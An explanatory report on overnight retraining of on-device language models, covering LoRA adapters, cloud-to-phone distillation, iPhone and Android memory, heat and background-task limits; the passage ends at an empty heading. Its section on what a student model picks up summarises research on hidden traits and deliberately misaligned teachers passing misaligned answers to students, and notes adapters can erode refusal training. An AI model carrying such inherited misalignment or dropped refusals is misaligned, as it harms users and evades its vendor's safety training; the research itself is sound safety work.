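# Overnight retraining of on-device AI models: methods, benefits, drift and misalignment

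## What is overnight retraining, and is anyone doing it?

Overnight retraining is a way to keep a small language model adapted to the person who uses it. The model is on-device, meaning it runs on the user's phone, laptop or robot. During the day it drafts, summarises and answers questions. At night, while the device charges, software trains the model further on recent material, checks the result and has an updated model ready by morning. The material can come from a larger model in the cloud, from many users at once, or from one user's messages and corrections. Researchers have run such updates on real phones, but as of early December 2026 no phone maker has announced them for its customers' language models.

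Speed and cost were reasons to put language models on phones before anyone thought of retraining them there. *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the phone maker Vivo that 300 million users, each making ten requests a day to a cloud model, would cost about 30 million yuan daily. Another reason is personalisation, since a single cloud model trained on everyone's data doesn't suit any one user especially well. The data needed to tailor it to a user is on their phone, where many people would like to keep it.

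### One user, one night

Suppose a plumber lets her phone draft replies to customers. The draft is polite but far too long, so she cuts it to two lines, adds her call-out fee and sends it. The phone now holds the customer's message and the reply she wanted, and by evening it has thirty of these useful pairs.

asaptf's *Adapt* (2026), an open-source library for iPhone and Mac apps, contains code for the rest of the night. Before it stores any example it strips out email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and phone numbers. Later it checks the device's temperature, battery and free memory, and if all three allow, it deletes expired examples, picks a sample of the remainder and starts training. The base model, meaning the shared model that the vendor ships, stays as it was. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of it. The library saves its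 progress every so many steps, so if the plumber picks up her phone at three in the morning the run can stop and carry on later.

The new adapter must then pass a fixed acceptance test before it replaces the one in use. The library keeps some of the user's examples out of training. For each of these, it calculates how improbable the user's real wording is under the old adapter and under the new one (the "loss", where lower is better). A statistical test then checks whether the new adapter's loss is lower consistently enough that the improvement is unlikely to be luck, at the usual 5% level. If so, the app switches to the new adapter, which took 8 milliseconds on a recent Mac. The old adapter stays if the new one does worse or if there are too few examples to tell. The software records the second case separately, because too little evidence doesn't mean the new adapter is bad. Restoring an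 earlier night's adapter requires changing a pointer from one file to another.

The developer's own demonstration shows why the test is useful. Over seven simulated nights, each continuing from the one before, the loss on held-back mail fell from 4.06 to 3.12 by the sixth night and then rose to 3.34 on the seventh. The demonstration did not yet use the automatic test, so the worse adapter went live. The test measures only how well the adapter predicts this user's writing, so an adapter that had stopped refusing dangerous requests could still pass.

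Instead of training the adapter itself, the phone could upload the examples to a server that trains it and sends it back by morning. That saves the phone's battery but gives up much of the privacy of training on the device.

Retraining doesn't have to happen at night. *LOCAL*, a system for assistants that carry out tasks on a user's machine, splits learning into small background jobs and fits them around the user's requests. *LOCAL* (2026) compares this with a more conventional cycle that pauses the model, trains it and resumes it, which took about 12 seconds. When both systems gave priority to the user's requests, the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 8.4 seconds in the conventional system and 1.4 seconds in *LOCAL*. The main argument for retraining overnight is that a sleeping user won't notice such delays.

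### What the training changes

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of matrix multiplications to predict what comes next. The numbers in those matrices are its weights. A vendor sets them by training the model on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, adjusting the weights to make the desired answers more likely.

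Letting every weight move is too much for a phone. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, explain that full fine-tuning has to keep three extra values in memory for each weight, and so needs several times the memory that running the model does. The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

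W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so 4,194,304 weights. Let B have 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A have 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Each has 16,384 weights, for a total of 32,768, or 0.8% of the number in W. The shared dimension, 8, is the adapter's rank. When a list of 2,048 numbers x reaches this layer, the phone computes Wx + B(Ax). Multiplying by A reduces the 2,048 numbers to eight, and multiplying by B turns those eight into 2,048 new numbers, which are added to Wx. Training adjusts only A and B, while W stays frozen.

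A real adapter repeats this across many matrices. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model of 1.7 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter on the main matrices of every layer has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes. The adapter mostly saves memory. Every training step still has to run forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model, so the arithmetic falls by only about a third, according to Geyko and colleagues, and a phone may need hours.

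Because W never changes, deleting a separate adapter restores exactly the model the vendor shipped. An update is therefore easy to undo, but it can still be large. The product BA is a full 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, and it can shift all four million entries of W at once, although only in patterns that eight directions can express. Those shifts apply to every request, including those unrelated to the training examples. After 300 training steps on 50 examples drove the training loss almost to zero, asaptf found vocabulary from the examples in unrelated answers.

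Fine-tuning a model for one person usually has two stages. The model first learns a task, such as drafting a reply or predicting a star rating, which requires varied examples from many people. Then it learns how one person does that task. Geyko and colleagues follow earlier work in giving each stage its own adapter. A server can train the task adapter once, on many people's data, and merge it into the base model. The per-user adapter goes on top and needs only the records already on the phone. In the plumber's case, the task adapter would enable the phone to write to customers, and the per-user adapter would teach it to write two-line replies that include the fee.

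### The alternative that changes no weights

The phone could also skip training and use retrieval instead. When the next customer writes, a search program could find the few most similar messages in the plumber's history and put them in the prompt, along with her replies and an instruction to match them. The model uses the examples only for that answer, and its weights don't change.

Retrieval can use a new record immediately, without waiting for the nightly training run. Deleting a record from the store also keeps it out of later prompts, but an adapter already trained on that record retains whatever it learned from it. Only a few records fit in a prompt, and they lengthen every request, whereas fine-tuning can draw on the whole history. The two methods can also be combined. To train a model to predict product ratings, Geyko and colleagues included in each training example up to four of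 the user's earlier reviews, chosen by a search formula for the words they shared with the new review.

Much of what people call AI "memory" is closer to retrieval than to retraining. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes ChatGPT remembering details about its users and the coding assistant Claude Code taking notes on their preferences and feedback. Such notes are stored outside the model's weights, so an assistant can recall the name of a user's dog without having been retrained.

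### Whose model changes, and who can inspect it

"The model updated overnight" can describe quite different events, and the difference decides who is in a position to find a fault.

In a vendor update, the company replaces the base model on everyone's device. It can test the new model for as long as it likes before release. Outside researchers can also test it on their own phones, and a fault they find on one phone will be on every other phone running that version.

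Federated learning improves one shared model using many users' data. Each device trains on its own records and sends weight updates, not raw data, to a server that combines them. Google has improved the word-prediction model in its Gboard keyboard this way. The operator has the finished model and can test it like any other, but can't read the examples it learned from, so an odd new behaviour is harder to trace to its cause.

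A per-user update changes only one person's model, so a million users would have a million slightly different models. The vendor can examine the base model and the training recipe, but if training happens on the phone, the resulting model exists on that phone alone. Only the user can readily test it, and most users wouldn't know what to try. If a server does the training, its operator has the adapter and could test it, as far as its promises about customer data allow. Per-user updates raise the hardest safety questions, and they are what people usually mean by a model that learns its owner.

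Vendor updates and per-user updates also interfere with each other. An adapter is trained for a particular version of the base model, and Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. They tested the effect of base-model changes on a film-tagging task with 19 users' histories. A new generation of a Qwen base model, with only the vendor's general adapter, was 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the old personal model. After a milder upgrade that kept the model's structure, the old personal adapter still loaded, but 23% of previously correct answers changed. A personal model's behaviour can therefore change overnight even when there is no new user data.

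One way to replace an old personal model is to have it answer a set of stored inputs, then train a new adapter to reproduce those answers. This took 38 minutes on a phone for a model with four billion weights, so it could run overnight while the phone charges. The new adapter keeps the user's preferences and presumably some of the old model's mistakes.

### What is running in late 2026

The language models that ship with iOS and Android have identical weights for every user, and Geyko and colleagues write that any personalisation is limited to what retrieval can place in the prompt. Apple's third generation of models includes two that run on-device. One has 3 billion weights. The other has 20 billion, stored in flash memory, and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Apple says it does not train these models on users' private personal data or their interactions.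 That statement could be read as covering only how Apple builds the models, in which case a phone that later trained a private adapter would not obviously contradict it, but Apple has not announced any such training.

Much of the software for delivering adapters to phones already exists. Phone platforms can load adapters on top of their built-in models, and Apple gives developers a toolkit for training LoRA adapters for its system model. Developers train these adapters in advance, on a Mac, with a dataset they choose, and the adapters don't learn from the person who later installs the app.

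The closest thing to the full design is an experiment in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which took the previous night's adapter for a model of four billion weights and continued training it on 882 examples with labels supplied on the phone. The run took about eight hours on each of two Android phones, with an external cooler attached. On 175 items from the following day, the updated model got 103 right. An adapter trained by the same recipe on a desktop graphics card got 108, a gap small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that a phone can do the computation properly, but the comparison doesn't measure how much better off the user was in the morning.

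iPhones have a further obstacle. On the iPhone 17 Pro that Geyko and colleagues tested, an ordinary background task lost access to the graphics processor within seconds of the app leaving the screen, so training had to run with the app open and the display lit. The scheduler in asaptf's library relies on that same type of background task, and its developer says plainly that nobody has yet measured the training on a physical iPhone. For now an independent app maker can't count on an iPhone to train quietly in a drawer. Apple, which writes the operating system, could change that.

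Start-ups make larger claims. Personal AI's *Welcome to MODEL-1* advertises a model unique to each customer. Me.bot's *AI for Personal Growth* describes a "lifelong personal model", a neural network trained on one person's memories, and contrasts it with retrieval. VentureBeat presented PIN AI's phone app as an option for people who want a model that retrains itself around their preferences. These product descriptions are weak evidence that any user's model weights change, let alone that they change every night.

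The better-documented companies sell training to organisations. River AI, founded by xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, raised $1.1 billion in August 2026. The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn* reports that it sells fine-tuning of openly available models, and Verdict adds that part of the money will go to its work on personal AI. Engram trains models on information specific to each customer, but AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes its first product as a tool for large shared workspaces. People who want a personal model that trains overnight still have to assemble it themselves from developer libraries or open tools such as sous-labs' *songe*, which is meant to train a local model while the computer is idle.

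## How does a larger cloud model update a small local one?

The usual method is distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to produce outputs similar to those of a large model (the teacher). A vendor can run both models on its own servers and ship the finished student to every customer as a new base model.

Apple seems to have built its current on-device models this way. Apple describes them only as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", whose large models are called Gemini. But *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Some months earlier, MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* relayed a report by The Information that Apple could have Gemini perform a series of tasks, then train smaller models on its answers and reasoning.

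### Distillation, one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a reply to one of the plumber's customers begins "First, turn off the", and only three tokens are at all likely to come next. The teacher gives "water" a probability of 0.7, "gas" 0.2 and "boiler" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

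The loss measures how far apart these two sets of numbers are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then averages the results, giving more weight to the tokens that the teacher finds likely:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)

= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

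(A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.) The loss is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Training works back from the loss to the weights. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. According to a formula in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), training pushes each score up or down in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that token. Here the score for "water" goes up in proportion to 0.2, while the scores for "gas" and "boiler" each go down in proportion to 0.1. The software repeats this at every position in every training text, and the student's weights shift a little each time.

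Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text gives the student less information than training on the teacher's full probabilities. The text contains only the token the teacher picked, so if that was "water", training pushes the student's probability for "water" towards certainty. The full probabilities also show that "gas" is a reasonable second choice. To use them, a developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers, and the two models should split text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared directly. Training from answers alone is known as black-box distillation, and *Towards On-Device Personalization* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also uses this term. The process in the MacRumors story sounds like black-box distillation.

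### Whose text should the student learn from?

If the teacher writes the training text, the student learns to predict each token that follows the teacher's writing, but on the phone it has to continue its own (*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, 2026). When a small model gets its first sentence wrong, it must continue from a sentence that the teacher would hardly ever have written, so its training will have included few like it.

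On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the text. The teacher then calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to choose each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess program that grades every move of a game, from brilliant to blunder. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version also needs the least compute, because it compares the two models only on the token that the student wrote. In the example above, the student gave "boiler" twice the probability that the teacher did, so if the student wrote that word, training would make it less likely. Versions that use more compute compare a shortlist of likely tokens or the whole vocabulary.

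This feedback is much denser than in reinforcement learning, where a model also trains on its own attempts but gets only one score per answer. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of openly available Chinese models. Their small models performed better with on-policy distillation than with reinforcement learning, and training took roughly a tenth of the computing time.

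It is less clear whether on-policy training, where the student writes the training text, beats plain distillation, where the teacher writes it. Piskorz and her co-authors trained students with 1 billion weights from teachers with 8 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, changing only one part of the training method at a time. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. On-policy training helped with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage didn't reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

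In this experiment, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, affected the student's older skills far more than on-policy training did. Many researchers had also expected on-policy training to protect those skills. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. These runs took place on servers and trained every weight, so an adapter on a phone may behave differently. Still, a vendor that plans frequent updates should probably worry more about the learning rate than about which model writes the text.

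*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues for a compromise in which the student model writes its answers once and the developer stores and reuses them. Reusing stored answers often works better than generating new ones throughout training. The method would also suit a phone, which could save the day's drafts and send them in the evening.

However, a cloud teacher can grade only the text it receives. Distilling on the plumber's real work would require her phone to upload her customers' messages and its own drafts. The vendor can avoid this by using public prompts, but then every user gets the same update.

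### Making the update personal

The cloud model can tailor the update to a user by writing more examples like the user's own. Zhong and colleagues designed a system called CDCDA-PLM to do this, because a single person's records are often too few to train on.

In the plumber's case, her phone would upload her old customer messages and replies. For each message, the cloud model would write five variations and a reply to each variation. "My boiler is dripping" might become "There's water coming out of my boiler". Software on the server would then filter the results. A small language model checks that the original and the variation each imply the other, which should catch changes of meaning. A word-overlap score removes near copies, and a length check removes variations that are much longer or shorter than the original. The phone would download what is left, mix it with the real records and train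 a LoRA adapter on both. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as star ratings, the cloud model varies only the input and the system keeps the user's real answer.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on six tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalisation. They trained a separate adapter for each user and compared it with one trained only on that user's records. They used two groups of users: those with the longest histories and a random sample.

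| Task | Measure | 100 most active users: own records only | With cloud examples | 100 random users: own records only | With cloud examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.580 |
| Tagging films | Accuracy | 0.243 | 0.391 | 0.072 | 0.217 |
| Predicting star ratings | Average error (lower is better) | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.460 |
| Writing news headlines | Word overlap with the user's own | 0.106 | 0.120 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
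| Writing titles for papers | Word overlap | 0.375 | 0.382 | 0.363 | 0.376 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | Word overlap | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.294 | 0.354 |

The extra examples improved results on every task in both groups. Filtering them also helped. On film tags, accuracy for the active users was 0.360 with all the cloud examples and 0.391 with the filtered set. For these users, four of the six tasks had only 100 test questions, so the improvement in choosing citations amounts to about eleven more right answers.

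The gains look less impressive when the model has to write something. This may be because the prompt that Zhong and colleagues print for generating replies contains the task instruction and the new message, but no sample of the user's writing. The new messages would then resemble those from the plumber's customers, but the replies would be in the cloud model's style. To check that the synthetic data suited its user, the researchers had another model summarise each person's preferences from the real and the synthetic records. Real and synthetic summaries matched better for the same user than for different users, but that could be because the subjects were the same, even if the writing style was not.

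The "cloud" model in this experiment had only 3 billion weights, as many as the smaller of Apple's two on-device models, and the student had half a billion. All the training ran on a workstation. The results don't show how much a really large cloud model would help. They also suggest that the device could avoid the upload by running a small generator of its own, an option Zhong and colleagues mention. As designed, the system sends raw personal records to a server and relies on the user's consent. If those records contain prejudiced remarks, the cloud model may write several new versions of each one, and the phone will train on them all.

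A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, would remove the need for a nightly training run. Developers train it on many people's histories until it can turn a description of a new user directly into an adapter. The plumber's phone would send a profile ("replies in two lines, always states the call-out fee") and receive an adapter made for her. But a profile might be a page long, while the rank-16 adapter described earlier has 17.4 million weights, so the hypernetwork must base most of the adapter on patterns among other users. The adapter could easily leave out a habit that few of them share.

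MobiLLM, a research design from 2025, splits training between the phone and a server. The phone runs the user's text through the frozen base model and sends the server the activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute. The server uses them to train a small side network that corrects the base model's output. The phone therefore doesn't have to run the backward pass of training, which needs a lot of memory. The raw text stays on the phone, but the activations may reveal much of its content.

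### What else the student picks up

A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. One case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They prompted a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these answers, without the animal prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal. Before this training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, up to 50.4% did when the model had its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) in both training and testing. The figure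 reached 97.9% when the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. Suppose fine-tuning moves a teacher's weights in a direction that produces a preference for wolves. This also changes, very slightly, which numbers the teacher tends to write. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so the student develops the preference too. In their tests, they found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights.

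Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can transfer without a shared start. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of runs met this standard, and the typical rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their original training data in a different order, 19% of runs met it, with a typical rise among them of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs. So with number lists, the effect is usually much weaker across models.

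On-policy distillation looks worse in this respect. The student wrote ordinary text, the software screened out any mention of the animal, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students did not consistently pick up more of it when their teacher came from the same base model. Screening the text fails because the teacher's probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, including animal names that are absent from the text. When Tang and colleagues also removed those names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000, so one night's data could be enough to pass on the preference.

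These findings have limits. Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks, disappeared when they trained every weight, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and use. The 50.4% figure for wolves fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt for the test. Tang and colleagues dispute that training every weight eliminates the effect, because they found transfer when they did so in their small model.

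That dispute hardly matters for personal adapters, because they normally use LoRA, often at ranks where Nief and colleagues saw strong effects. A phone assistant is also likely to have the same system prompt in training and in use.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless taste for wolves. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers by fine-tuning well-behaved models on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started as a copy of the original model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. In runs where the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers first removed any that were misaligned. An AI judge scored the results, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

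The original Llama model, with 8 billion weights, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test prompts, and the teachers did so for 83.3%. Students trained on the teachers' filtered text reached 57.6%. On-policy students, which trained on none of the teachers' text, reached 67.2%, and students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities reached 71.5%. In another on-policy test, removing misaligned answers from the student's own output before each training step did not change the final rate.

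The choice of prompts had a large effect. When maths problems replaced the everyday prompts, the Llama students ended up between 24.5% and 31.8%. Training misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher brought them back to nearly their original level.

These teachers were bad by design, and each had the same starting weights as its student. A phone model is smaller than its cloud teacher and can't have identical weights, which probably weakens the effect, at least when the student learns from text alone. It is unknown how much this protects against a trait as serious as misalignment. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's known faults might miss related ones.

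It's worth testing the teacher and the finished student as well as reading the training data. A vendor can run both tests before it ships a new base model, but this is harder with a system like CDCDA-PLM, where a fault in one cloud model could reach a huge number of private adapters that the vendor can't inspect.

### When the vendor replaces the base model

After the vendor changes the base model, an old adapter may not load, or it may load but behave differently, as in the film-tagging experiment described earlier.

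This creates a lot of work even for adapters that aren't personal, as Apple's toolkit shows. The toolkit let app developers train an adapter of about 160 megabytes for the system model, but each release matched only specific versions of that model. To support customers on different versions of the operating system, a developer had to train an adapter for each. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to repeat a standard evaluation for every adapter and model version. It says they should also evaluate for AI safety, but that page doesn't explain how.

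Apple no longer supports adapters as of iOS 27, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. The last release of the toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with iOS 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers to a different framework, Core AI. An app maker who had planned to add per-user adapters to Apple's built-in model would now have to ship a separate model with the app.

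Where adapters survive, the simplest remedy is to train a new one from the user's stored records, which works only if those records still exist. The asaptf library, for instance, deletes expired examples, so an adapter trained for a year may hold the phone's only record of some habits.

The old personal model can also act as the teacher. The 38-minute phone procedure described earlier does this with stored inputs. Trans-LoRA, a method from 2024, has a language model write the inputs, so the user's original data isn't needed. Other methods reuse the old adapter without distillation. PortLLM adds it unchanged to the new base model, which requires the two base models to have the same structure. LoRASuite handles bigger changes between the base models. It compares their weights to match corresponding layers, converts the adapter to fit, and then fine-tunes it briefly.

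All these methods are designed to preserve the adapter's performance on its task, but a good score on film tags or maths problems doesn't show whether the model is safe. The vendor may have trained the new base model to refuse requests that the old one answered. An adapter from the old model can weaken that training even if its task score stays the same. If the old model is the teacher, the new adapter may also learn the old model's answers to those requests.

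## Can a phone do the training, or must the data go to the cloud?

A recent phone can train a personal adapter by itself. Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for a model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro, and they were about as good as adapters trained on a server. Their measurements suggest that training on a day's new text would take about ten minutes. The harder problem on that phone is getting permission to train while the owner is asleep.

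### Why training needs more memory than use

When a phone runs a model, it can discard most of each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. Training goes through the layers twice. The forward pass produces a prediction, and the backward pass works back from the loss to calculate each trainable weight's gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the loss. This calculation requires the numbers that entered the layer on the forward pass, called activations, so the software has to keep them until the backward pass reaches that layer. The optimiser, which uses the gradients to update the weights, usually stores two more values per weight: a running average of recent gradients and one of their squares.

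Three billion weights take up 6 GB at the usual 16 bits each. Training also needs a gradient and two optimiser values for every weight, which bring the total to 24 GB at the same precision, not counting activations. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, and iOS shuts down an app that uses more than about 6 GB.

Three techniques made the training fit, including a LoRA adapter and 4-bit storage of the frozen weights. The adapter removes nearly all of the extra 18 GB, because the optimiser stores nothing for frozen weights. Storing those weights at 4 bits cuts their size to roughly a quarter. Each weight becomes one of 16 levels, and every group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset that convert the levels back to approximate values.

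Gradient checkpointing, the third technique, reduces the memory for activations. The model has 36 blocks, each containing several layers. With 1,024 tokens of text, the activations inside one block occupy 282 MB, so keeping them for all 36 would take about 10 GB. The software saves only each block's input, at 8.1 MB apiece, and recalculates the rest one block at a time during the backward pass. Geyko and colleagues fitted a formula to the peak memory:

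36 × 8.1 MB + 282 MB + 3,610 MB ≈ 4,180 MB

The first term is the saved inputs, the second is the one block being recalculated, and the third is everything else, including the frozen weights. The measured peak was 4.1 GB. Recalculating the activations made training 15 to 23% slower.

The limit of 1,024 tokens covered 92% of the records in the users' histories, and the software cut the rest short. A model with 8 billion weights was too big. iOS shut the app down when the texts reached 512 tokens. The model could train on texts of up to 256 tokens, but only 0.3% of the records were that short.

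A larger model might fit in the phone's memory if training skipped the backward pass. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) studies a method that nudges the weights in a random direction, runs the model, nudges them the opposite way and runs it again. It then moves the weights towards whichever version had the lower loss. This takes about as much memory as using the model, but each comparison gives so little information that training takes far longer. The memory saving may also be small, because *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) reports an ordinary backward pass that uses only slightly more memory than the random method.

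### Time, heat and battery

The iPhone started at 166 training tokens per second and slowed to between 83 and 89 as it heated up. Half of that slowdown came within six minutes. Letting the phone rest didn't help. A one-second pause after every step cut the number of steps per hour by 8 or 9%, and longer pauses cut it further. A one- or two-minute speed test will therefore make on-device training look about twice as fast as it is.

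Once the phone was hot, its speed barely changed, so the time and energy a run takes depend almost entirely on the number of tokens. Each training token took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules. The phone trained on product reviews, going through each user's history three times. A history of 405 records took 1 hour 44 minutes on battery power and used 47% of a charge. With 987 records, the fully charged phone shut down a little over halfway through. Plugged in, it finished the same job in about seven and a quarter hours.

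Nightly updates are much smaller than these runs. One user's reviews, formatted for training, had a median length of about 530 tokens. If the plumber's thirty pairs of messages were that long, she would produce about 16,000 tokens a day. Rounding up to 20,000, three passes come to 60,000 training tokens:

time ≈ 60,000 × 0.0112 s + 13 s ≈ 685 s, or 11 minutes

energy ≈ 60,000 × 0.04 J = 2,400 J, or 4.3% of a full charge

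The 13 seconds is a fixed overhead from the researchers' fit. The real time could be shorter because the phone, though it has no cooling fan, would take much of the run to get hot.

Retraining on the plumber's whole history every night soon becomes impractical. After a month, the run would take 5.6 hours and use more energy than the battery holds. After six weeks it would fill an eight-hour night, and after a year it would take nearly three days. An overnight system on a phone therefore has to continue from the previous adapter and train mostly on new records. It can also use replay, which mixes earlier examples into each new round. Replaying as many old tokens as new ones would double the time and energy needed, to about 23 minutes and 9% of a charge.

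Training on the phone will probably come to take less time and energy, since part of the slowness came from software written for running models rather than training them. The backward pass reads the 4-bit weights in a different order from the forward pass, so it needs its own code to run quickly. MLX, the Apple software the researchers used, contained such code, but it had a bug and nothing called it. Fixing it cut the 405-record run from 2.55 hours to 1.74 and reduced energy use by a third. Only one of ten other packages they examined had fast code for this step. Training adapters on just the last 24 of the 36 blocks made training on the phone another 34 to 45% faster, and lowered accuracy on film tags by about one percentage point in a server test.

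### Why an iPhone can't do this overnight

An eleven-minute training run is useful only if the operating system allows it. iOS offers two relevant kinds of background job, and both have limits. The first runs while the phone is idle. According to Apple's *BGProcessingTask*, it can run for minutes, but the system may interrupt it and will end it when the user picks up the phone. As described earlier, it also loses access to the graphics processor (GPU). The second kind, which Apple added in 2025, lets an app finish a long job after the user switches to something else. It can request the GPU only on supported devices, and the iPhone 17 Pro reported that it wasn't one.

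App developers ran into the same limit. In *BGContinuedProcessingTask GPU access* (2026), a thread on Apple's forum, one developer complained in February that no device running iOS 26 supported background GPU access, although Apple's documentation had suggested otherwise. In *BGTaskScheduler.supportedResources incorrectly reports no GPU support for BGContinuedProcessingTask on capable hardware* (2025), another developer thanked an Apple engineer for an answer and wrote that the feature was limited to iPads with an M3 chip or better.

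Apple tells developers that energy is the most fundamental limit on background work. This justifies restricting that work when a phone is running on battery, but much less so when it is charging. iPhones already wait until they are charging to index photos and run backups, and Geyko and colleagues suggest doing the same with training.

### Android phones and laptops

Android is more permissive. Google's *Support for long-running workers* explains how an app can keep a job running for more than ten minutes while showing a notification, and gives "crunching on an ML model locally" as an example. An app can also tell Android to wait until the phone is charging and idle, as Android Engineers' *Android WorkManager* shows. Google's *Foreground service timeouts* says that apps built for Android 15 or later can run each of two types of background service, data syncing and media processing, for only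 six hours in any 24. The plumber's nightly update would fit easily within six hours.

The longest trial with real users also took place on Android. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 28 students a health assistant for three months. Each student's phone collected steps, heart rate and sleep from a smartwatch, used templates to turn them into questions and answers, and trained an adapter on them at night. The model had only half a billion weights, and the researchers simulated some of the long-term data to test training runs of more than 100 hours. The trial still shows that an ordinary app can do everything from collecting records to using the new adapter without sending the raw records to a server.

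Continuous training kept the phones' processors hot and slowed charging, so Geng and colleagues had the software pause after each step while the battery was below 80%. In a test on one phone, the battery reached full charge sooner with these pauses. The iPhone tests don't contradict this result because they measured how much training the phone completed, not how fast it charged.

Memory and speed vary a lot between Android phones. In one set of tests, two phones with 8 GB of memory needed extra memory-saving techniques to train the models, while a 16 GB phone and a MacBook Air did not. Geng and colleagues' software is also slow because it runs only on the phone's main processor (CPU). Training the half-billion-weight model on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning took 39 hours on the 16 GB phone.

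Using the GPU helps, but some phones have much faster ones than others. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) gives the company's own timings for a model with 1.7 billion weights:

| Hardware | One pass over the data | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card | 5.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Apple M3 Pro, a laptop chip | 40 minutes | 5.3 hours |
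| Adreno 830, a phone GPU | 1 hour 40 minutes | 13 hours |
| Mali-G715, a phone GPU | 7 hours 40 minutes | 61 hours |

One phone GPU took more than four times as long as the other, so a company couldn't promise every customer the same nightly schedule.

A laptop has fewer of these problems. It can train while open and plugged in, often has more memory than a phone, and in many cases has a fan. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes training adapters on a single expensive machine, an Apple M5 Max with 128 GB of memory, in a process that could run without a network connection. The plumber's phone could in principle send its records to her own laptop overnight and download the adapter in the morning. That would avoid Apple's restriction without giving her customers' messages to another company.

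### Sending the data to a server

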